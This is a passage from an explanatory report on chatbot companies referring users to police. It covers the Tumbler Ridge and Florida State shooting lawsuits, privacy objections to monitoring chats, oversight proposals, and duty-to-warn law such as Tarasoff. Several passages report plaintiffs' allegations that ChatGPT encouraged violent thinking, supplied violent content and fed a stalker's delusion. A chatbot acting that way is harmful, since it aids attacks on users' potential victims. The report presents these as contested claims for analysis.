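A referral can give police evidence that reflects badly on the company's own product. Marple told the *Times* that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer such evidence, because a chat about a mass shooting might also contain useful advice from ChatGPT. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, an investigator at OpenAI found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the company gave the logs to the police even though they were embarrassing. But the attack had already happened, and police investigating it might have found the chats anyway. It takes more candour to report a user when no crime has occurred and the police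 would otherwise never see the chatbot's answers.

Careful review also costs money, and users may leave a service that they think will report them. The Gebala complaint alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety because fixing ChatGPT would mean losing market share and "its path to an IPO", a sale of shares to the public. That allegation is mainly about how the chatbot behaves. The September complaints are more relevant to referrals because they allege that the company's global affairs team overruled its investigators, which OpenAI denies.

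These incentives can also favour reporting. A company facing dozens of lawsuits over one unreported user has a strong reason to report the next, even on weak evidence. OpenAI has faced public anger both for scanning chats and for not calling the police. A company that sets its own threshold for reporting can raise or lower it in response to the latest criticism, and its users have no say.

In *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026), a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, writes that OpenAI is behaving rationally by offering concessions that might head off binding legislation. The paper does not accuse the company of bad faith. Altman had promised to report threats directly to the RCMP, review previously flagged accounts and give Canadian experts access to the company's safety office. Bélisle-Pipon called the result "the same unaccountable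 architecture with a faster trigger".

In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) told Canadian ministers that OpenAI's worry about needless police visits was "not entirely unreasonable", but that the decision to alert police could not be "a company's unilateral call". They also oppose a law that focuses mainly on mandatory reporting. They want a regulator to oversee the reporting thresholds and how companies design their chatbots.

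### What criteria, experts and figures would fix

Geist would require companies to publish the standards they use to escalate a case beyond a flag or a ban. Outsiders could then compare companies and criticise a bad standard before someone died. But a company could still apply a sensible standard badly, and outsiders could not tell without seeing the case. And if the company can change its standards whenever it likes, the public would learn of a change but could not stop it.

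The New York University proposal would go further by requiring companies to follow the policy they disclose and holding them accountable for doing so in good faith. This would discourage managers from ignoring the policy to avoid bad publicity, but it might also encourage companies to write vague policies that are hard to break.

The outside psychologists, law enforcement specialists and other experts whom OpenAI consults may recognise danger or harmless fantasy that its own staff would misread. But in Van Rootselaar's case some staff already wanted to call the police, so another expert on their side would have changed the result only if the company's leaders had listened.

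Regular figures could reveal patterns that no single case shows. If referrals fell sharply while the number of dangerous chats stayed the same, OpenAI would have to explain why. In February 2026, O'Leary promised transparency about police reporting, but the company did not publish its first total until the end of October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome and no way to check the number, though the company linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had helped. Because a company can always find a few successes, the public also needs to know how many referrals did not help.

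Even complete figures would not show whether OpenAI was right not to report a particular person to the police. An independent auditor could read a random sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed or closed with a ban, and publish how often it would have called the police. This would test the company's judgement while leaving each decision to the company, but it would find most mistakes too late to prevent harm.

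Bélisle-Pipon would take the decision away from companies. He wants Parliament to set the thresholds and an independent body to assess flagged chats, with professionals who can tell violent thoughts from intent and who answer to public law. That body would have no product to protect, but it could still become defensive after a missed attack, as a company might, and it would have to work quickly enough to deal with a user like Ikner. More strangers would also read private conversations, most of which were written by people who were never going to hurt anyone.

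## The view that private chats should not be watched for the police

Before OpenAI can refer Martin, the invented warehouse worker, to the police, its software has to search every ChatGPT user's chats. Privacy advocates object to the search itself. A better threshold or an independent panel would change which users the police hear about, but the company would still watch everyone who uses ChatGPT.

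Several of these advocates accept that the police should sometimes see a person's chats to prevent a killing. They oppose routine monitoring because people tell chatbots so much, and some may stop confiding in them once they know a company is watching. They also worry that the company would report some people by mistake, and that governments could make it look for things other than violence.

### What people confide

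In December 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, compared a chat log to a handwritten diary. People ask chatbots questions they would not admit to anyone they know, and one thread can reveal someone's health, politics and grief. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) called chatbots "the world's most trusted strangers". Their users describe symptoms, legal strategies and emotional crises, but have no equivalent of professional secrecy to protect what they write.

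Some features of chatbots encourage people to share personal information. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked to a chatbot at length after losing their father, and felt understood because it remembered earlier conversations. Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) looked at women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. They gave more personal details because the chatbots asked follow-up questions and because they wanted answers that fitted their own case.

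Teenagers also confide in chatbots. Jim Richberg, head of security at the cybersecurity company Fortinet, told a privacy conference that more than one in seven North American teenagers take mental health advice from a chatbot every week, according to Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians' privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). He said almost none of their parents know.

Both studies rely on self-reports, so they are better evidence of why users confide than of how many do. But the privacy argument doesn't depend on most chats being intimate. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and if even a small share of them confide in it, OpenAI's software is searching the private thoughts of millions of people.

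Whether companies should refer chats to the police depends partly on whether a chatbot is more like a diary or a therapist. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines referral policies using contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting where the person gave it. A patient who threatens to kill someone can expect a therapist to consider warning others, but people don't expect the police to read their diaries without a warrant. Privacy advocates who compare ChatGPT to a therapist have therefore accepted some referrals, while the diary comparison rules out nearly all of them.

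### Whether people will stop confiding

EFF warns that without privacy protections, people will hold back from using chatbots to learn, express themselves and seek help. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences.

The best evidence for this view comes from studies of government surveillance. In a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, Hannaford (2026) cites a 2013 survey of American writers by PEN America and the FDR Group. The public had just learned that the National Security Agency was collecting phone and internet data on a vast scale. The survey found that 85% of the writers were worried about government surveillance, but only 16% had avoided writing or speaking about certain topics. Jonathon Penney studied behavior rather than self-reports, and found that views of Wikipedia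 articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the same revelations.

Neither study involved chatbots, which people use for different reasons. Bélisle-Pipon, the health ethicist, argues that people disclose distress to chatbots because the exchange feels private and free of judgement, so the most vulnerable may stop if they could end up talking to the police. He acknowledges that nobody has studied this effect.

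There are hints of this view in two sources. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), seven participants worried about how platforms monitored or used their data, and one feared "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction". Al-Sibai quoted a concern that criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes, could not safely use a chatbot that might report them.

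But people have kept using chatbots. ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users six months after OpenAI disclosed that it might refer people to the police. The participants who confided in empathetic chatbots mostly did nothing to protect themselves, which suggests that they weren't thinking about who might read their words. Total use could also keep growing while some users avoid one subject, and news of police raids could make many more users cautious.

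If a chilling effect exists, it could make referrals less useful. Suppose Martin reads that OpenAI reports people like him, so he doesn't tell ChatGPT about his anger at his supervisor. ChatGPT then cannot urge him to get help, and OpenAI has nothing to flag. How much he loses depends on how ChatGPT would have answered. Missing a calm reply that sent him to a counsellor would be a real loss. But the Tumbler Ridge families allege that ChatGPT encouraged violent thinking, and a user is better off without such encouragement.

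### When a report brings the police

On 3 April 2026, officers from RAID, an elite French police unit, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg. According to Particle News, he had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or France's domestic intelligence service. The FBI alerted the French authorities through Pharos, a portal for reporting illegal online content. Police searched his home and found no weapon, and prosecutors later dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. The man had a history of psychiatric problems and was involuntarily hospitalised after custody.

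It is hard to say whether the report was a mistake. The man had named a kind of victim and asked for a weapon, and the police could not know that he was unarmed until they looked. He may also have needed treatment. But a raid by armed officers is a frightening and risky way to reach someone who is ill, and prosecutors were not willing to pursue a case against him.

Euronews' *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (December 2026) described a similar response to a user who, frustrated with Claude's answers, had threatened in the chat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. A bomb threat can be serious even when someone makes it in anger from overseas. Like Anthropic's San Francisco referral, though, this case involved a threat to the company itself. Anthropic has good reason to protect its staff, but it is not a neutral judge of how dangerous its angry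 customers are.

Neither raid is known to have caused a death or injury. Advocates still have reason to fear that a mistaken referral will one day lead officers to shoot a confused or frightened person.

They also fear that mentally ill people will suffer most. Someone in a psychotic episode may write openly about enemies, weapons and missions, while a careful attacker may write nothing alarming. A search for alarming language could therefore flag many people who are ill and few who are about to kill, though its error rate would have to be measured. A police visit can also do more harm to someone who already believes that the authorities are after them.

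There is less evidence for the claim that minorities would suffer most. Reviewers may misread slang or a second language, and a police visit can be more dangerous for someone whose community has a bad history with officers, or who could lose the right to stay in the country. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the race, nationality or health of the people they report, so outsiders cannot check whether referrals fall more heavily on some groups. In the second part of a 2026 study, Christakis complains that the public can see almost nothing of the criteria, volumes and error rates. OpenAI has since released one quarterly total, but no error rate.

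Some referrals do lead police to a real victim. TechSpot reported that OpenAI contacted the FBI about Darren Zhou, a ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County, Florida, who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police identified the woman and found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages. They charged him with stalking and making electronic threats, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. A fair account of mistaken reports would weigh cases like Strasbourg against cases like this one, but only the companies know how many of each there are.

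### Beyond shootings

A system that searches chats for murder plans can search them for other things. The company already has access to the conversations, so it only has to change what its classifiers flag and what its reviewers escalate. EFF gives examples of questions people might not want the authorities to see, such as how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest, or escape an abusive relationship. Where abortion is a crime, the question about pills could become evidence.

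Hannaford cites a Canadian precedent from 2022, when, he writes, people who had lawfully donated to a protest came under financial surveillance and banks froze accounts. He considers the protest peaceful, but the government treated the blockades as a public emergency. The government could act quickly because banks already held the records and knew their customers.

No AI company is publicly known to have volunteered a user's questions about abortion or a protest to the police. The women in the reproductive health study worried about surveillance and prosecution. The study found no evidence that services such as ChatGPT engage in "proactive surveillance". That may be accurate for questions about reproductive health, but it is too broad as a general claim, because OpenAI had announced seven months earlier that it looked for users planning to harm others.

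OpenAI's exceptions already extend past violence. When Altman called for an AI privilege in September 2025, he also allowed for human review of "societal-scale harm", such as a massive cybersecurity incident. Few people would object to that exception, but it shows how easily a company can add one.

Lawsuits could lead AI companies to watch for more kinds of behavior. Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a US free speech group, called OpenAI's monitoring an "entirely predictable course correction" after people sued the company over the actions of unwell users. By the same logic, a wave of lawsuits about drug deaths would give OpenAI a reason to watch for drug users.

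A law could limit referrals to threats of serious violence and forbid other uses, but someone would have to enforce it. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that Canada's federal privacy commissioner can publish findings but cannot order a company to change its practices or fine it for refusing.

### When the police ask first

The authorities can also compel companies to hand over chats. In the United States, officers usually need a search warrant to obtain what a person typed, so they must persuade a judge that the chats probably contain evidence of a crime. They can get a name, email address or payment record with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain.

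OpenAI counts these requests every six months. The latest figures do not yet show how often it complied.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, not chats | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Chats or files | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for chats nearly doubled between the two periods, and the other two kinds almost tripled. The table omits US national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to report only in wide ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 of them in the second half of 2025.

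In an emergency, OpenAI can give police data without a warrant if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. In late 2025, it gave data in response to one of ten emergency requests. It did not explain why it gave none for the other nine. It may have had no matching account or doubted that there was an emergency.

OpenAI refers users to the police more often than the authorities ask it for chats, though less often than they ask for account details. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, while governments made 146 requests for chats or files in the previous six months. Per month, OpenAI made more than twice as many referrals as the authorities made requests for content. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that in August an OpenAI spokesperson declined to give them a total, so the public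 could not have made this comparison then.

To a privacy advocate, it is troubling that nobody outside OpenAI checks its referrals to the police, when a judge normally checks a demand for chats before the police see them. EFF wants companies to warn users before complying with a government's legal demand, so that users can contest it. EFF did not discuss referrals, but a user whom OpenAI refers to the police has no similar chance to object.

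Police can also use a prompt to identify the person who typed it. *Precedent*, from heise online, describes the first documented case. A suspected administrator of a darknet site mentioned using ChatGPT and revealed some of his prompts, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The US Department of Homeland Security then ordered OpenAI to hand over the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations.

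Officers in that case had one suspect and an unusual prompt. EFF is more worried about orders that would make a company search everyone's data for a phrase. Some police forces have already used such orders with search engines. The same kind of order could demand the identity of every user who asked about abortion pills, including people suspected of nothing else. Stanford CIS (2026), a Stanford University centre on internet law, summarised legal scholar Paul Ohm's argument that such searches are probably unlawful. Ohm still expects them to spread to chatbots.

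These demands strengthen the case for keeping fewer chats. Reviewers need past messages to recognise someone like Martin, but the police can demand any messages the company keeps for this purpose.

### Chats that OpenAI's staff cannot read

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect danger without letting OpenAI employees read what customers write. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains the design. The system is for businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software and have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the models' replies. It does not cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

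If a warehouse company sets up an assistant for its staff on these terms and an employee types threats about a supervisor over several days, the messages stay on computers that the company controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores messages on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

Earlier safety systems for these customers checked each exchange separately. The new one examines related exchanges together, because a dangerous pattern may appear only across several. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later about remote access and the security tools that might detect it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quoted her as saying that the questions together might point to a cyberattack.

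If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives an alert giving the risk's category and severity, but not the messages. OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against the customer's account. The warehouse company gets the full alert and can investigate using its own records. It may then share the messages with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

OpenAI's staff would therefore have little to tell the police about the employee. They would know which customer was involved and what kind of danger an automated system had found, but not what the employee wrote. The warehouse company could call the police, and officers with a warrant could demand the messages from it. OpenAI's one exception to its rule is that it keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, so that staff can review and report them as US law requires.

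The system mainly keeps a business's chats private from OpenAI, and the employee may not feel much safer. OpenAI can't read the threats, but the employer can, and some people would rather have a stranger at OpenAI read their messages than their boss. Software also still searches everything.

The design would not work well for referrals either. Staff who saw only a category and a severity could not tell a threat from a chapter of a crime novel. If OpenAI extended the design to ordinary users, it would have to stop making most referrals or make them based on automated classification alone, and the second option would be worse for privacy than the present system.

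Anthropic, by contrast, required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The company argues that it needs the logs to catch attacks that span several requests. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that isolated messages reveal too little, so a promise to look only at the worst single messages would not satisfy either safety staff or privacy advocates.

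### Exceptions for threats to life

Defenders of referrals reply that threats to kill have never been completely confidential, even when made to a therapist. They argue that reporting a user who tells ChatGPT about a murder plan therefore takes away no privacy that a therapist would have promised.

Until recently, no big chatbot service kept users' conversations secret from the company running it. On 13 May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read a user's conversation with its AI, because the processing takes place inside hardware that Meta cannot see into. Christakis welcomes this kind of design because a company can't refer, hand over or leak a conversation that it cannot read, but he recognises that the company also can't step in to prevent harm.

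Privacy advocates can accept an exception for threats to life and still object to searching everyone's chats to find the people it covers, which is a better position than absolute secrecy. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, told the March conference that Canadians need protection from "imminent harms", in a way that respects privacy and includes "appropriate thresholds". He did not say what those thresholds should be. Hannaford would allow the state access only for serious, imminent and credible threats, and would still require a warrant, through a process fast enough to be useful.

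However, police need some reason to suspect a person before they can ask for a warrant. The grand jury found that nobody had received an early warning about Ikner, so nobody would have asked for his chats. Police in Tumbler Ridge had dealt with Van Rootselaar before, but they would still have needed grounds for a warrant and some idea that she had used ChatGPT. A rule that lets police see chats only after they suspect someone protects the privacy of almost every user but misses attackers who have given no sign of danger outside their chats.

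Such a rule would still let a company make its chatbot safer. Even in a service like Meta's, no employee has to read a conversation for the chatbot to tell a suicidal user where to find help or decline to discuss weapons. A safer chatbot might have given Ikner fewer answers on the morning of the attack. But under the rule, nobody at OpenAI would have read Van Rootselaar's chats in June 2025 or argued about whether to call the RCMP.

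## Whether the law already requires a warning

As of early December 2026, no court in the United States or Canada appears to have held that a chatbot maker must tell the police about a dangerous user. Federal courts in California and Florida are considering OpenAI's requests to dismiss lawsuits that raise the question. Judges develop the law of negligence case by case, so the plaintiffs could win without a new statute, but they first need an exception to a strict general rule.

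### The general rule

In most US states, a person who sees a stranger about to step in front of a bus has no legal duty to shout a warning. People may have a moral obligation to help a stranger when doing so is easy, but American courts have mostly declined to enforce it.

The same rule covers people who fail to stop somebody else from doing harm. Judges often cite the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under its rule, nobody has to control another person's conduct to protect a third party unless they have a special relationship with that person or with the third party. Parents have such a relationship with their young children, as do schools with their pupils. According to LMU, Colin Doyle, who teaches at LMU Loyola Law School, told CBC News that the legal system generally "disfavors" making a company responsible for other people's independent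 actions.

OpenAI had no relationship with the people at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, so the families need to show that it had one with Van Rootselaar. Proving that the shooting was foreseeable is not enough. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued two sports bodies. The California Supreme Court held that foreseeability and public policy can limit a duty to protect but cannot create one. A plaintiff must first establish a special relationship or some other recognised basis for the duty.

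### *Tarasoff v. Regents*

The best-known special relationship is between therapist and patient. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* recounts the case that established it. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. The therapist's superior then decided not to try again to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

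Her parents sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court accepted that patients need confidentiality, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

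The therapist in *Tarasoff* had called the police, which is what the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI should have done. The court still let Tatiana Tarasoff's parents pursue a claim against him. Their claim against the campus police failed because the officers, who knew about the threat and had held Poddar, had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff. That part of the ruling helps OpenAI because it means knowing about a threat is not enough to create a duty.

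California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985. A psychotherapist is now liable for failing to protect others only if a patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim". The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Most other states recognise some version of the duty, according to VOX-Pol.

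Suppose Martin, the warehouse worker, tells a Californian therapist that his supervisor "won't be laughing much longer". The victim is easy to identify, but the therapist has to judge whether the ambiguous remark amounts to a serious threat. The remark would be harder to dismiss if Martin also mentioned the gun and asked about the evening shift.

### Whether OpenAI is like a therapist

Fortune (2026) describes the logic of *Tarasoff* as a duty to act for anyone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and is in a position to address it. OpenAI fits that description well, but so did the campus police, who owed Tarasoff no legal duty. The plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI's position was closer to the therapist's than to the officers'.

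Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, made this argument in a court filing on 29 October. He said that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI and Altman replied that they and ChatGPT are not "licensed psychotherapist[s]" under California law.

The 1985 statute protects only licensed therapists, so OpenAI cannot rely on its limits. A judge who extended the 1976 ruling to OpenAI would have to decide whether to apply similar limits. Without them, OpenAI would have a broader duty than a psychiatrist, which would be strange.

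OpenAI has a better argument about professional standards. The 1976 court could judge a therapist's decision by the standards of a profession that examines and treats patients, while people who review chats belong to no comparable profession. But OpenAI employs trained investigators and consults experts on violence, and the plaintiffs could compare its decision with its own written threshold.

A therapist also has more control over a patient than OpenAI has over a user. Therapists can change a patient's treatment or start the process of confining someone, whereas OpenAI can refuse requests, close accounts and pass on information. But Poddar was an outpatient who had stopped treatment before the killing, so the court cannot have required day-to-day control.

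US courts have been reluctant to find that websites owe their users this kind of care. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a social network owed no duty to a man who died after buying drugs from another user. The network had only connected the two men and passed on their messages. ChatGPT writes its own replies, so OpenAI cannot rely on that decision as heavily as a social network could.

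The families' case is strongest on what OpenAI knew. According to McIntyre, they claim that two OpenAI reviewers judged Van Rootselaar a credible danger to others and wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. The law usually treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer, so if the families prove this claim, they will not have to argue about what a more careful reviewer would have noticed.

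OpenAI can reply that its reviewers saw much less than a therapist would. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that police knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the chats. That is some reason to avoid reading too much into the chats, but a weaker reason to keep them from the police, who could have combined them with what they already knew.

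The families have more trouble showing that there was an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a violent young offender into his mother's custody even though he had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood. He killed a young boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim, and it doubted that a general warning to the neighbourhood would have helped much.

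As far as the public record shows, Van Rootselaar's June 2025 chats concerned a shopping mall, not the school she attacked. The families can answer that they wanted OpenAI to tell police about one user, not to warn everybody who might visit a mall. The distinction makes sense, because police can question a suspect without knowing whom the suspect means to attack. But a judge who accepted this argument would still have to go beyond the limit that California sets for therapists.

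Another lawsuit has a more obvious victim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a complaint by a woman, suing as Doe, who says she reported a user's abuse to OpenAI. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. The user later faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe already knew about the danger, so a court could find that OpenAI should have ended his access without deciding whether it should have called the police.

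### Creating a danger or promising protection

The general rule that people aren't liable for failing to help doesn't protect those whose own conduct creates the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station without requiring a special relationship, because the station's broadcasts had encouraged the dangerous driving.

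The families' claim that ChatGPT encouraged and advised Van Rootselaar is closer to *Weirum* than to *Tarasoff*. One advantage is that it does not depend on whether OpenAI resembles a therapist. But it concerns the duty not to assist, so winning on it would not establish a duty to warn.

A company can also take on a duty by choosing to protect people. Someone who volunteers to watch children at a swimming pool and then wanders off may be liable if a child drowns, even though they didn't have to volunteer. Lawyers call this negligent undertaking. Under the *Restatement*, someone who undertakes a service for another, and should recognise that it is needed to protect third parties, must perform it with reasonable care. If they don't, they are liable to an injured third party if their carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that someone else owed the victim, or if the harm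 resulted from someone's reliance on the service.

OpenAI searched for violent users, paid people to assess them and had a procedure for calling the police. The plaintiffs could argue that it had undertaken to protect the public and then did so carelessly. But the June 2025 ban probably left Tumbler Ridge no worse off than if OpenAI had never looked at the account, and OpenAI had not taken over the RCMP's job. An argument based on reliance may be more promising, but the plaintiffs would need to show that a parent, officer or teacher did less because they trusted OpenAI to report danger, and nobody has publicly said so.

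A duty based on an undertaking also covers only what the defendant undertook to do. If OpenAI undertook to report only imminent and credible risks, the plaintiffs must show that it applied that test carelessly. The alleged recommendation from its investigators would be useful evidence.

### OpenAI's defences in California

OpenAI first asked the California court to send the lawsuits to British Columbia. A US federal court can decline a case if a foreign court could hear it adequately and much more conveniently. According to MLex, OpenAI argued that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials were all in British Columbia, where a California court could not subpoena them. The company also said the shooting raised questions about the province's firearms regulation and schools, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

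The individual plaintiffs answered on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing Van Rootselaar's account was based in California, and that British Columbia's rules on wrongful-death claims could leave some families with little more than funeral costs. Their point about the reviewers is probably the more persuasive, because the June 2025 decision is at the centre of the negligence claims and the people who made it could be called to testify in California. As for the wrongful-death rules, the US Supreme Court held in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that less generous foreign law should not normally count for much, unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it is no remedy at all.

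OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss the claims on their merits on Wednesday 18 November 2026, and McIntyre reported it the next day. Bot Mutiny, relaying a TechCrunch article, dated the request to Monday 7 December. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that OpenAI had filed the motion weeks earlier and that a version with fewer redactions became public on 7 December.

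In the motion, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, including those filed by the province and the local school district. They denied any duty to warn the police and argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, as it does books and video games.

OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As Bot Mutiny noted, OpenAI was not necessarily denying that ChatGPT gave the answers the plaintiffs complain about.

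The totals are hard to interpret without the logs. Van Rootselaar exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and published reports on the motion do not show how many refusals concerned violence or which account they came from. If ChatGPT refused hundreds of violent requests on the second account, the plaintiffs could ask why nobody at OpenAI reviewed that account. The recommendations to seek help suggest that ChatGPT did not present itself as a substitute for a therapist, but also that it had repeatedly detected signs of distress.

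The two sides also disagree about changes to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025. The plaintiffs say updates made it easier for Van Rootselaar to obtain violent content. OpenAI says she disliked the newer version, which kept giving her safer answers, and announced that she would use another company's AI. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. A drop that large would weaken the claim that ChatGPT led her to the attack, though a few remaining conversations could still matter a lot.

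A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The refusals are therefore more likely to help OpenAI with a jury than at this stage. But if the judge accepts OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn, he or she could immediately dismiss the negligence claims over not alerting police.

### The chat logs and the Stored Communications Act

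On 3 December Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused OpenAI's request to keep all the quoted chats secret. She found that the company had not shown compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in court records, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the messages.

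OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act to argue for secrecy. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor any other authority in the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She allowed redactions of specific guidance on making weapons and of references to living third parties. But she refused to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems were central to the cases.

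The order required the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and most of their briefs publicly on 8 December. It did not release the complete logs. Bot Mutiny reported that the parties still had to negotiate over those and that Corley gave them 14 days to submit a joint sealing request.

Corley's finding on the Stored Communications Act could matter well beyond these lawsuits. Congress passed the Act in 1986, mainly with email and remote computing in mind. It bars some services that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing the contents of those messages unless an exception applies, so a company covered by the Act needs an exception before it can send a user's chats to the police.

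The Act applies fairly easily to email, because the provider carries a message from one person to another. But a ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own software. If that makes OpenAI the recipient, the company can consent to disclosure itself, just as someone who receives a threatening letter can show it to the police. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that OpenAI lacks the power to consent. Her ruling leaves open whether the Act can ever apply to a chatbot, and another court could reach a different result after fuller argument.

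Even if the Act does apply, its emergency exception lets a provider give the authorities the contents of messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so OpenAI would not have broken the Act by staying silent about Van Rootselaar, and her victims cannot use the exception to establish a duty to warn.

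The exception gives a company a reason to require imminent danger before it refers a user to the police. If the Act applies and an investigator is worried about a user but sees no emergency, sending that user's chats to the police without consent might be illegal. The emergency exception also covers only disclosures to US federal, state and local authorities. A company worried about this could send chats to the FBI for a foreign police force, as OpenAI did in the Brazilian case, or argue that users had consented by accepting its terms. The Act may therefore have complicated a report to the RCMP in June 2025, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from reporting an emergency.

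### The widow's suit in Florida

The widow of a man killed at Florida State University alleges in a federal lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI's reply, which Law360 reported, depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the attack.

Plaintiffs can establish foreseeability more easily under Florida law than under California law. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a defendant whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people within it. The plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant foresaw the particular accident. The widow can therefore argue that OpenAI could foresee that some user would ask ChatGPT for help with a shooting, even if nobody at the company had heard of Ikner.

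That would help her claim about ChatGPT's answers more than a claim about failing to warn. A Florida appeals court refused to adopt the *Tarasoff* rule in 1991. The legislature later required psychiatrists and some other therapists to tell the police about a patient's specific threat against an identifiable person. None of Ikner's published messages contains such a threat, so a therapist who had read them might have been alarmed but had no statutory duty to report him.

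Law360 reported that the widow also disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence. Courts do not protect all speech that contributes to harm. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers to proceed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

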